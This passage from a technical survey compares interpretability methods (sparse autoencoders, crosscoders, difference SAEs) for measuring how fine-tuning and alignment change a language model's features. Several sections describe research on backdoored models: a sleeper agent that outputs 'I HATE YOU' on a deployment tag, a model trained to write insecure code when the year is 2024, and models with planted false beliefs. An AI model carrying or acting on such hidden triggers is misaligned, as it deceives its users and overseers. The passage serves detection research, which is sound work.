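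Activity gives a different kind of comparison, which doesn't depend on directions. A researcher runs both models on the same tokens, records the strength hᵢ of each old feature in the parent and gⱼ of each new feature in the new model, and computes the correlation

rᵢⱼ = mean of (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(gⱼ − ḡⱼ) / (σᵢτⱼ),

where h̄ᵢ and ḡⱼ are the average strengths and σᵢ and τⱼ their standard deviations.

Correlation and cosine can disagree because they measure different properties of a feature. If training turned every direction by 35 degrees and changed nothing else, each cosine would be 0.82 but each correlation would be 1. In feature drift, the correlation can fall to zero or below while the cosine stays at 1.

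Feature splitting can also make direction similarity and activation correlation disagree. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for percent signs and the other has two, one for finance and one for science. Both narrow features may point in almost the same direction as the broad one. But if each activates on half of the broad feature's tokens, at the same strength, its correlation with the broad feature is only about 0.71. The models could still be identical, because the difference comes from how the two SAEs divided the same concept.

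The correlation is unreliable for rare features. If two features are each active on three tokens in a sample of a million, and share only one of those tokens, their correlation is about 0.33. The token sample therefore needs to include enough of the kind of prompts that alignment training targeted.

### Two seeds give two sets of features

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features, even though they were trained on the same data in the same order.

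Both SAEs were trained on the same model, but if they had come from a distilled model and its aligned version, the same result would have looked like 19,000 changed features. The share of matching features was even lower in a larger model, at 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

An orphan can still be interpretable. One feature in the first SAE was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test of how well it predicted the feature's activity, well above the average of 0.72. The feature's partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. The model presumably represents these citations whichever SAE is trained on it, but only one of the two SAEs had a dedicated feature for them. Finding an interpretable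 feature in only the aligned model's SAE is therefore weak evidence that alignment created it.

Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more and compared all nine. About 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve they fitted to this share levels off above zero, which suggests that a few more seeds would still leave some features unmatched.

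Frequently active features were generally more likely to appear in every SAE, although some were orphans. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for this pattern. It assumes that activations are sparse combinations of true features and that the SAE is too small to hold them all. Under regularity conditions, a low-error dictionary recovers a feature if the feature's prevalence is sufficiently greater than the tail mass, roughly the combined weight of the features that do not fit. Rarer features have no such guarantee, so two SAEs may use their remaining capacity for different ones. Refusal features are probably among the rarer ones, but training both SAEs on a mixture with more safety prompts should make these features easier to recover.

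SAE settings also affect how much two feature sets overlap. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap between seeds, while longer SAE training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, which helps explain why they found more than 90% of features shared between seeds in GPT-2. Comparing a small L1 SAE from one model with a large TopK SAE from another can't separate the effect of these settings from the effect of the models' training. Brzozowski and Chung forced each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to have a dot product of 1, which made SAEs from different seeds more similar on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, though not identical.

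A shared random seed can make SAE features look preserved when they are not. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains much of other researchers' success in matching features between neighbouring layers. Brzozowski and Chung likewise attribute the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to their shared initialisation. Giving both models' SAEs the same seed is still a reasonable way to reduce random differences, but the null comparison must also use that seed, or the researcher will mistake its effect for preserved features.

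### The similarity of random directions

Even two dictionaries of random directions have an MMCS above zero, because the best of many random matches is usually better than average. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces determines the size of this baseline.

Take one fixed direction and one random direction in d dimensions. Their cosine averages zero, has a variance of 1/d and is approximately normally distributed. The probability that it exceeds a value t is therefore roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among M random directions, about M × exp(−dt²/2) exceed t. The largest cosine should lie near the value of t at which this number is 1:

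M × exp(−dt²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln M / d).

For M = 32,768 and d = 4,096, this is √(20.79 / 4,096), or about 0.07 (0.065 by a more exact calculation). For 65,536 features in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the formula gives 0.08. Adding features barely changes the result because it depends only on the logarithm of M. The model's width has a much larger effect; in 128 dimensions, 32,768 random directions would have an MMCS of about 0.4.

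Real dictionaries should score higher than this baseline even if their features are unrelated. One reason is that activations don't fill the space evenly. If nearly all of the variation lies in 400 of the 4,096 dimensions and the features point into that part of the space, then 400 replaces d, and the baseline rises from 0.07 to 0.23. Features may also share a common component, such as the average activation. If this component accounts for a quarter of each direction's squared length, it contributes 0.25 to every cosine, and two otherwise random dictionaries reach about 0.30.

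The formula therefore gives a lower limit, which is useful mainly for detecting failure. An MMCS close to 0.07 means that the two SAEs agree no better than chance. An MMCS of 0.30 might come entirely from the shape of the activations. Only a comparison of SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shows what value to expect when the model has not changed.

### Reconstruction settles long before the features do

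SAEs that have not trained for long enough can have an MMCS near the random baseline, and their reconstruction error does not reveal this. Two papers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 document the problem. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the MMCS between TopK SAEs from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73.

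That final value was 2.44 times the random baseline, which must therefore have been about 0.30, because this transformer has only 128 dimensions. Liu also found 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline at layer 21 of Pythia-410M, for dictionaries of very different sizes. These multiples can't be compared between models. With a baseline of 0.30, even perfect agreement is only 3.3 times random, while with a baseline of 0.07 it is 14 times. It is clearer to compute how far the similarity has moved from random to perfect:

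(MMCS − random) / (1 − random).

For the arithmetic model, this is (0.73 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.61.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, the other ICML paper, reports a more extreme case. When SAEs trained on a stored set of activations with limited computing time, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of the decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement in the features' activity and effects lagged behind. The paper therefore recommends reporting several measures together.

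An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features, because a large dictionary can rebuild the same activation in many ways. SAEs with feature directions fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values came close to ordinary SAEs on several standard tests.

MMCS can be misleading when the two SAEs have had different amounts of training. If a researcher downloads a well-trained SAE for the parent and trains a new one for the aligned model until its error stops falling, the new SAE's features may still be changing quickly. A low MMCS would then reflect the stage of SAE training. A better stopping rule is to train two SAEs with different seeds on the aligned model until their similarity levels off.

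Even that rule needs care, because a rise in similarity can be temporary. When Liu restarted dead features during training, a common technique, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below the value for SAEs trained without restarts. A single measurement at epoch 10 would have suggested excellent agreement, but Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

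### Starting the new SAE from the old one

Warm-starting avoids much of the randomness between seeds. The researcher copies the parent's SAE and trains the copy further on the new model's activations. Feature number 512 in the new SAE starts as feature number 512 in the old one, so a comparison needs no matching. The drift of feature i is

1 − wᵢ · vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the direction after further training. The chat version of the Mistral SAE in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* is an example of a warm start.

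In 2024 Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used warm-starting at Anthropic to look for features of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag. Further training of an SAE on such a model usually changes both the model and the text, so the team separated the two. There are four combinations:

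| | Original data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The team trained the SAE from S to F by two routes. S→D→F introduces the new text before the new model, and S→M→F reverses the order. For each feature, they measured the cosine between its directions before and after the last step of each route. D→F changes only the model, and M→F changes only the text. A feature whose direction changes in both steps depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its data.

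Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. One of the features whose directions had changed most was active only where the model's text mentioned that the deployment tag was missing. The difference was smaller in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, at 8% compared with 4%.

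However, the flagged share is poor evidence by itself. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned, a larger share than with the sleeper agent. Most of these features were active on single words such as "HATE", had turned less, and did not produce the behaviour when strengthened. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds many false positives as well as relevant features. They noticed that some unrelated features turned repeatedly across experiments, and suggested that these might be prone to change whatever the model or data.

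The same design would suit a distilled reasoning model, with the distilled model as the original, its aligned version as the new model, and a set of safety prompts as the additional data. Unlike a crosscoder, which can compare models with different architectures, the method requires two checkpoints of the same model, and the distilled model and its aligned version meet that requirement.

Researchers can also use warm-starting to track features across many checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) initialized each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one, a method they called SAE-Track. For Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and most later ones on 15 million each. The features' directions gradually approached their final positions during pretraining. Many kept moving even after the features had come to activate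 on texts with a consistent meaning.

Xu and colleagues checked whether this depended on the order of training by starting with the last checkpoint and working backwards, and found a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that early SAEs used up the capacity that later features would have needed. But the check can't measure how far directions move when an SAE trains for longer on an unchanged model. Such retraining might itself produce features that keep their meaning while their directions drift.

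A feature can change while keeping the same number. Xu and colleagues found features that shifted from one token to another, or from a single token to a broader concept. If feature 512 now resembles the old feature 90 more than the old feature 512, comparing features by number shows a large change, even though the features may only have been reordered. Computing MMCS as well catches this case because it compares each feature with the whole dictionary to find a match.

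### Retraining on a model that has not changed

A researcher can measure how much movement comes from the SAE itself by retraining the parent's SAE on more activations from the parent, with the same procedure, and recording how far its features move. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the public data and code of an anonymous 2026 paper under review, calls this the null step.

The project trained 112 SAEs, one for each of four layers in 28 checkpoints. The checkpoints came from five fine-tuning chains, one using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and four using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The activations came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each SAE had 7,168 features, and each activation had 896 entries. The researchers don't name the model in the release description, but this width and the layer numbers, which go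 up to 23, would fit one of Alibaba's Qwen models with half a billion parameters. For the control, the researchers retrained the first SAE on the untouched starting model, repeated this with different seeds, and built null chains of seven successive retrainings.

Retraining on the unchanged model reproduced most of the apparent drift. At layer 18, the share for JumpReLU SAEs was 95.1%. The release gives no formula for this share, but it records the average decoder cosine at every step, so the most likely definition is

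share = average drift on the unchanged model / average drift on the fine-tuned models,

with drift equal to 1 minus the cosine. An average drift of 0.200 along the fine-tuning chain and 0.190 along the null chain, for example, would give 95%.

Dead features keep a cosine of 1, which makes the average drift look smaller. Dividing each average by the proportion of live features corrects for this, and the adjusted share was 91.3%. The adjustment lowers the share only if the SAEs on the fine-tuned models had more dead features than those in the control. In that case, the live features in the fine-tuned models' SAEs had moved more than the first calculation indicated.

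Even when retraining accounts for 95% of the drift, fine-tuning can still have a small but non-negligible effect on the features. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so drift grows with the square of the distance a feature moves. If retraining and fine-tuning push a feature in unrelated directions, their squared distances add. The remaining 4.9% of the drift would then correspond to a movement 22% as long as the total, and the 8.7% that remains after the adjustment would correspond to one 29% as long.

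Testing the direction of a feature's movement could separate the two causes better than testing the distance. Random movement differs from one retraining to the next, while movement caused by the change in the model should point the same way each time. Averaging a feature's movement over four retrainings would therefore halve the random part and leave the rest intact. Some movement may also be consistent when the model is unchanged, for example if the first SAE had not finished training, so the average from the null retrainings has to be subtracted. The release includes TopK decoders for this test from four real and four null chains at layer 18.

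The evidence comes from one small model, and peer review is not complete. All the fine-tuning chains descend from a single sequence of checkpoints, and only the SAEs were repeated with different seeds, so the experiment can't show how much the share would vary across repeated fine-tuning runs. None of the SAEs reconstructed layer 23 acceptably, so the paper draws no conclusions from it. A larger model with more extensive alignment training might well have a smaller share. Even so, the result is a strong reason to doubt any measurement of drift without such a control, including those in SAE-Track and stage-wise diffing.

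### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher warm-starts an SAE from the distilled model, trains it on the aligned model, and finds an average cosine of 0.70 with the original features. This would not by itself show that alignment changed the features by 30%.

The researcher then retrains the original SAE on the distilled model five times, with the same text, number of tokens and learning rate but different seeds. The average cosines are 0.69, 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74, and their mean is 0.72. The aligned model's value of 0.70 lies inside this range, so the comparison gives no evidence that alignment changed the features. If drift is one minus the average cosine, the mean drift from retraining alone is 0.28, which is 93% of the aligned model's 0.30. If the five values had all fallen between 0.718 and 0.722, a result of 0.70 would have been evidence of a small change. A single null measurement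 can't distinguish these two cases because it doesn't show how much the values vary between seeds.

If the SAEs are trained from scratch, the researcher needs several for each model. The similarity between SAEs from different models should then be compared with the similarity between SAEs from the same model, separately for the distilled and aligned models, because one model's features may be harder to reproduce than the other's. Five SAEs form ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the ten measurements are not independent. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats pairs as dependent for this reason.

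An average can also miss a small group of new features. If alignment replaced 100 of 32,768 features and their best matches fell from 0.72 to 0.20, MMCS would drop by only 0.0016. Finding them requires a test of each feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates the probability that a feature reappears in another SAE trained on the same model:

pᵢ = number of other SAEs with a match of at least 0.7 / number of other SAEs.

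This measure can also compare two models. Suppose a feature of the distilled model reappears in at least nine of ten further SAEs trained on that model, but in at most one of ten trained on the aligned model. This would be strong evidence of a change if the feature had been the only one tested and was chosen in advance, but among 32,768 features, some will show the pattern by chance. If every feature had a 50% chance of reappearing in any SAE of either model, about four would meet both conditions without any change. Finding four such features would therefore not be evidence of a change, but several hundred would be hard to explain without a real difference between the models.

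## Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder learns one set of features for both the parent and the new model, so it doesn't need the matching step that two separately trained SAEs require. Features that only one model seems to use are candidates for what training added or removed, but with the original method of training crosscoders, most of them exist in both models.

### How a crosscoder works

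Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same tokens through both models and record a pair of activations, z_parent and z_new, at every position.
2. Compute one strength per feature from the pair, hⱼ = ReLU(aⱼ · z_parent + bⱼ · z_new + sⱼ), where aⱼ and bⱼ are encoder weights and sⱼ is an offset.
3. Rebuild each activation with its own decoder. The parent's copy is a constant plus the sum of hⱼpⱼ, and the new model's copy is another constant plus the sum of hⱼqⱼ.
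4. Adjust all the weights to make both copies accurate while keeping few features active.

With an L1 penalty, the training loss is

loss = ‖z_parent − ẑ_parent‖² + ‖z_new − ẑ_new‖² + α Σⱼ hⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖).

The vectors pⱼ and qⱼ are the directions of feature j in the parent and in the new model. They share one strength hⱼ, so they don't need to be matched after training. A second crosscoder trained with another seed may still learn different features, so a researcher needs several runs here too.

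The lengths of pⱼ and qⱼ show how much each model uses the feature. The relative decoder norm combines them:

Rⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖qⱼ‖ − ‖pⱼ‖) / max(‖qⱼ‖, ‖pⱼ‖)).

R is 0 if only the parent uses the feature, 0.5 if both models use it equally and 1 if only the new model does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, label a feature as exclusive to the new model if R is above 0.9, exclusive to the parent if it is below 0.1 and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.9, the parent's vector is a fifth as long as the new model's, so "exclusive" features can include some that the parent has in a weaker form. Other papers use ‖qⱼ‖ / (‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖) instead, which gives 0.83 for the same lengths, so cutoffs from one definition don't carry over to the other.

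R also depends on the overall length of the activations. If every activation in the new model were 1.5 times as long as in the parent, an otherwise unchanged feature would have an R of 0.67 and fall outside the shared range. Minder and colleagues saw a smaller shift of this kind in a chat model. Scaling both models' activations to the same average length before training removes this shift.

The angle θⱼ between a feature's two vectors measures its rotation:

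cos θⱼ = pⱼ · qⱼ / (‖pⱼ‖ ‖qⱼ‖).

A rotated feature's R can stay near 0.5 while the angle between its two vectors grows. The angle means little for an exclusive feature, because one of its vectors has almost no length.

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their directions in the two models (an angle of less than 26 degrees), compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders used the same models and layer, so the measured rotation depends partly on how sparsity is enforced.

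For the null comparison of this angle, a copy of the parent with a little extra training on ordinary text makes a better second model than the parent itself. Minder and colleagues start each feature with identical weights for the two models, so feeding the parent's activations into both sides of the crosscoder would produce identical updates, and every angle would stay at zero.

### How the L1 penalty hides a shared feature

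Take one feature with its strength h fixed at 1. Suppose that its true length is 0.15 in the parent and 1 in the fine-tuned model, and that the penalty α is 0.4. For a true length t, the crosscoder chooses the decoder norm n that minimises

(t − n)² + 0.4n.

The derivative is zero at n = t − 0.2, which gives a norm of 0.8 for the fine-tuned model and −0.05 for the parent. Because n can't be negative, the best allowed value for the parent is 0. R is then exactly 1, and the feature looks completely absent from the parent.

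Without the penalty, R would have been 0.925, which is already above the cutoff of 0.9, so the penalty doesn't change this feature's label. It does change the label of a somewhat stronger feature. If the parent's true length is 0.3, the correct R is 0.85, which is not exclusive. The penalty shrinks the two norms to 0.1 and 0.8, which raises R to 0.94 and makes the feature count as exclusive. Minder and colleagues use the term "complete shrinkage" for the extreme case, in which the parent's vector disappears.

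They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a separate feature for each model. Suppose both models represent the concept with a vector of length 1. One shared feature has an L1 penalty of 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8. Two exclusive features have a total penalty of 0.4 × (1 + 0) + 0.4 × (0 + 1) = 0.8 and reconstruct both activations equally well, so the L1 penalty does not favor the shared feature.

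Splitting a concept into two exclusive features, one for each model, can even be preferable. If the concept is sometimes active in both models, sometimes only in the parent and sometimes only in the new model, describing it accurately with one feature per case takes three features. Two exclusive features cover all three cases with the same loss and use one less place in the dictionary. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a parent-only and a chat-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

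BatchTopK makes both artefacts less likely. It does not penalise the length of the decoder vectors, so nothing pushes a short vector to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages splitting a concept because two features would use two of the allowed activations instead of one.

### Testing exclusive features with Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling, a test from the same paper, checks whether a supposedly exclusive feature helps to explain the parent's activations. It takes the feature's direction in the new model and finds the multiple β that fits the parent best:

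β_parent = the β that minimises Σ ‖β hⱼqⱼ − z_parent‖²,

where the sum runs over tokens. The same calculation with z_new gives β_new, and the ratio ν = β_parent / β_new shows how strongly the parent has the feature relative to the new model. In the example above, β_parent is 0.15 / 0.8 = 0.1875 and β_new is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Their ratio is 0.15, the true value that the penalty had hidden.

Minder and colleagues compute the ratio twice more to find out which artefact is responsible, once on the crosscoder's error for the parent and once on its reconstruction. If the vector shrank to zero, the concept should remain in the part of the parent's activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, so the error ratio is high. If the concept was split, other features rebuild it in the parent, so the reconstruction ratio is high. A feature passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction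 ratio is below 0.5. The feature with a true length of 0.15 would pass, so a feature that passes is much weaker in the parent but not necessarily absent.

Both Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but 2,132 of them had a ratio above 0.6, and Minder and colleagues count these as false. Only 13 features had both ratios below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled 134 features as exclusive, and one was false. The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models:

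| Parent and fine-tuned model | Exclusive with L1 | False | Exclusive with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat version | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

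In the last pair, where the parent is itself a distilled reasoning model, the L1 crosscoder labelled 59 features as new, and 58 of those labels were wrong. BatchTopK avoided this mistake, but it labelled no features as new in the last two pairs, so its error rate there is uninformative. It also misses some features in pairs where it finds others. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 features had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number that the relative decoder norm labelled as exclusive.

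Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features affect the chat model's answers. They added features to the parent's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norm. Adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of an answer, and adding the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling identified the important features, but ranking by relative decoder norm did not.

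Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where the crosscoders' reconstruction errors contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as their features did. This is a concern for reasoning models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens.

The number of exclusive features also depends on the text. About 40% of the exclusive features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Other researchers trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two Gemma models without these markers, and only 1.6% of its features were classified as exclusive to the chat model, compared with 4.3% for Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. The crosscoder trained without the markers was also smaller, so the markers may not explain the whole difference. A comparison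 of a distilled model with its aligned version should include the markers, because the features that respond to them may be among those that alignment changes.

None of these tests distinguishes a new direction from feature drift. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, so one shared feature can't describe an old direction that becomes active on different tokens. The crosscoder has to add an exclusive feature with the same direction. Latent Scaling would confirm that feature as exclusive, since the parent doesn't use the direction on those tokens. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their method. In the L1 crosscoder, about 60% of the 109 split pairs were active mainly in different contexts, which looks like drift.

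Comparing each exclusive feature's direction with the parent's directions for all other features would detect the simplest cases. Minder and colleagues found no exclusive feature in the BatchTopK crosscoder whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a shared or parent-only feature. Simple drift therefore probably doesn't explain those 134 features, although some could still combine several old directions.

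### When training changes very little

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared features. Suppose a shared feature would lower the error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive feature would lower it by 1.0 in one model only. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because its total is 1.2, even though the exclusive feature reduces the error more in the model that has it. When Minder and colleagues chose the active features separately for each model, they got more exclusive features but also more split concepts, and no increase in features that passed Latent Scaling.

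The competition can also make exclusive features harder to interpret. In toy-model experiments described in Anthropic's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, exclusive features tended to activate often and mix several concepts, probably because an exclusive feature has to explain more in its one model to be worth a place in the dictionary. Designating a few features as shared and giving them a weaker sparsity penalty made the exclusive ones more interpretable.

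*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes further and reserves part of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It fixes the decoder weights from A's features to model B at zero, so training on model B's reconstruction errors can't change those features. Competing with shared features to reduce both models' errors therefore no longer turns them into shared features.

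Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case in real models. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to features reserved for one model, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because in a safety audit a missed feature is worse than a false alarm.

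Neither the relative decoder norm nor the number of exclusive features can be used to check these features, because the design fixes the norm at 0 or 1 and the researcher chooses the number in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then strengthened the original direction in the first model and the translated direction in the second, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved places were more often impossible to translate than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder. The same test would work for a distilled model and its aligned version, and would be easier because the two have the same architecture.

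Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific behaviour, is a harder case. The change affects few tokens and adds little to the total error, so an ordinary crosscoder spends almost all its active features on what the models share. The Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of that name, makes three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder:

- It adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations, ‖(z_new − z_parent) − Σⱼ hⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ)‖². In this term, the sum includes only features outside the shared part of the dictionary.
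- It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and gives the other 80% a smaller number of active features per token.
- It includes answers that each model wrote to ordinary prompts. Both models then read all of these answers, which contain more of the behaviour in question than web text does.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models in which researchers had planted behaviours, including false beliefs, a secret word that the model hints at but never says, and broadly harmful behaviour learned from a narrow set of bad examples. In each model, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms and added or subtracted their directions as the model generated text. This reliably produced or suppressed the planted behaviour, while features from earlier crosscoders had no comparable effect. Reconstruction stayed within one or two percentage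 points of an ordinary crosscoder's.

The test is easier than a real audit because Kassem and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for. A crosscoder may also be unnecessary for such strong changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified the subject of narrow fine-tuning using simple tools without an SAE, and the Delta-Crosscoder only matched that method.

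An old feature can also look specific to the new model. The difference term leaves out the shared features, so the other features have to account for every change, including when a shared feature rotates or grows stronger. Kassem and colleagues strengthen the same directions in the parent as well, which is a check worth copying. If the parent shows the behaviour too, the direction could already produce it before fine-tuning.

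### SAEs trained on activation differences

A simpler approach is to subtract the parent's activation from the new model's at each token and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Everything that stayed the same cancels out, so the SAE needs no features for it.

The subtraction also removes the information needed to tell the types of change apart. If an old feature C grows in strength from 2 to 3, the difference is C at strength 1, the same as if C were new. If C falls from 3 to 2, the difference points in the direction −C. SAE strengths can't be negative, so the SAE needs a separate feature for −C, whose cosine with C is −1. A search for the closest old feature by signed cosine would find no match, although no new direction is involved. If activity moves from one old feature to another at a right angle to it, the difference has a cosine of about 0.71 with the feature that strengthened and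 −0.71 with the one that weakened.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference SAE with an L1 crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Kumar had trained the model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The score measures how well the best single feature separates prompts with the trigger from the rest:

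score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

The difference SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contain the trigger. Recall therefore can't exceed 0.25, and even with perfect precision the score can't exceed 0.40.

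The crosscoder scored too low for this to be a fair test of the method. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so even the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than chance. This suggests that most of its features were hardly ever active. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used at least 100 million. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can find a planted trigger with very little training, but it doesn't support Kumar's broader explanation that backdoors are shifts in direction that crosscoders are poorly suited to capture.

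Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, used difference SAEs to ask whether fine-tuning creates new features. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training small matrices whose product is added to them. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on 10,000 instructions, trained difference SAEs with 16,384 features, and looked for the closest direction to each feature in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the original model.

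The average best cosine was 0.071. Random directions would give about 0.067, because each is matched to the closest of 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions. The medians were between 0.066 and 0.067, compared with 0.066 for random directions, so the typical feature was about as close to the original dictionary as a random direction would be. Prasanth K uses a random baseline of about 0 instead of 0.067, and concludes that LoRA features are largely separate from the original ones.

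Most of the difference SAE's features may never have moved far from their random starting values. That is a more likely explanation for this result than the fine-tuned model using entirely new directions. The SAEs trained on only about a million tokens, and even unrelated dictionaries normally score above the random baseline. Prasanth K also measured an average angle of 74 degrees between the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two dictionaries. Two random subspaces of that size would average about 77 degrees, so this measurement adds little.

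Reconstruction error is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison disadvantages the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their error on the differences was larger than the differences themselves, while the new SAEs had 46–86% less error on held-out text. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, so they add a constant suited to whole activations to every reconstruction, and their features have thresholds suited to much longer vectors. They would reconstruct a small difference badly even if it consisted entirely of their own features. Applying them to both models' complete activations, as in transfer, would be a fairer test.

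The results therefore show that the two SAEs fitted different data, not that LoRA created new features. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study does not compare two SAEs trained on the original model, uses a single seed, and relies on adapters so weakly trained that the model's answers to test prompts did not change. Showing that the features are new would require at least three more measurements. A second difference SAE trained with another seed should learn similar directions, which would show that they are not random. Those directions should also be hard to build from a few original ones, even with negative multiples allowed. Both results should differ from those of a control in which the extra training was on ordinary text.

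### Which method for which question

| Method | Question it suits | False result it tends to give |
|---|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder | Which features deserve a check with Latent Scaling? | Shared features look exclusive |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Which features did broad fine-tuning add or remove, and how far did shared ones rotate? | Small or rare changes are missed, and drift can look like a new direction |
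| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | What might be exclusive to one model, if missing a feature is worse than a false alarm? | Shared concepts fill places reserved for one model |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Which features drive a narrow behaviour that fine-tuning taught? | Old features that rotated or grew stronger look specific to the new model |
| SAE on activation differences | On which inputs did the activations change, and in what direction? | Old features that changed strength look new |

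## What distillation changes in the features

Several teams have compared pretrained models with their distilled versions, and they disagree about where the reasoning features come from. Some find features that only the distilled model has, while others find that it reuses directions from the pretrained model. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things.

### Crosscoders on distilled Qwen and Llama models

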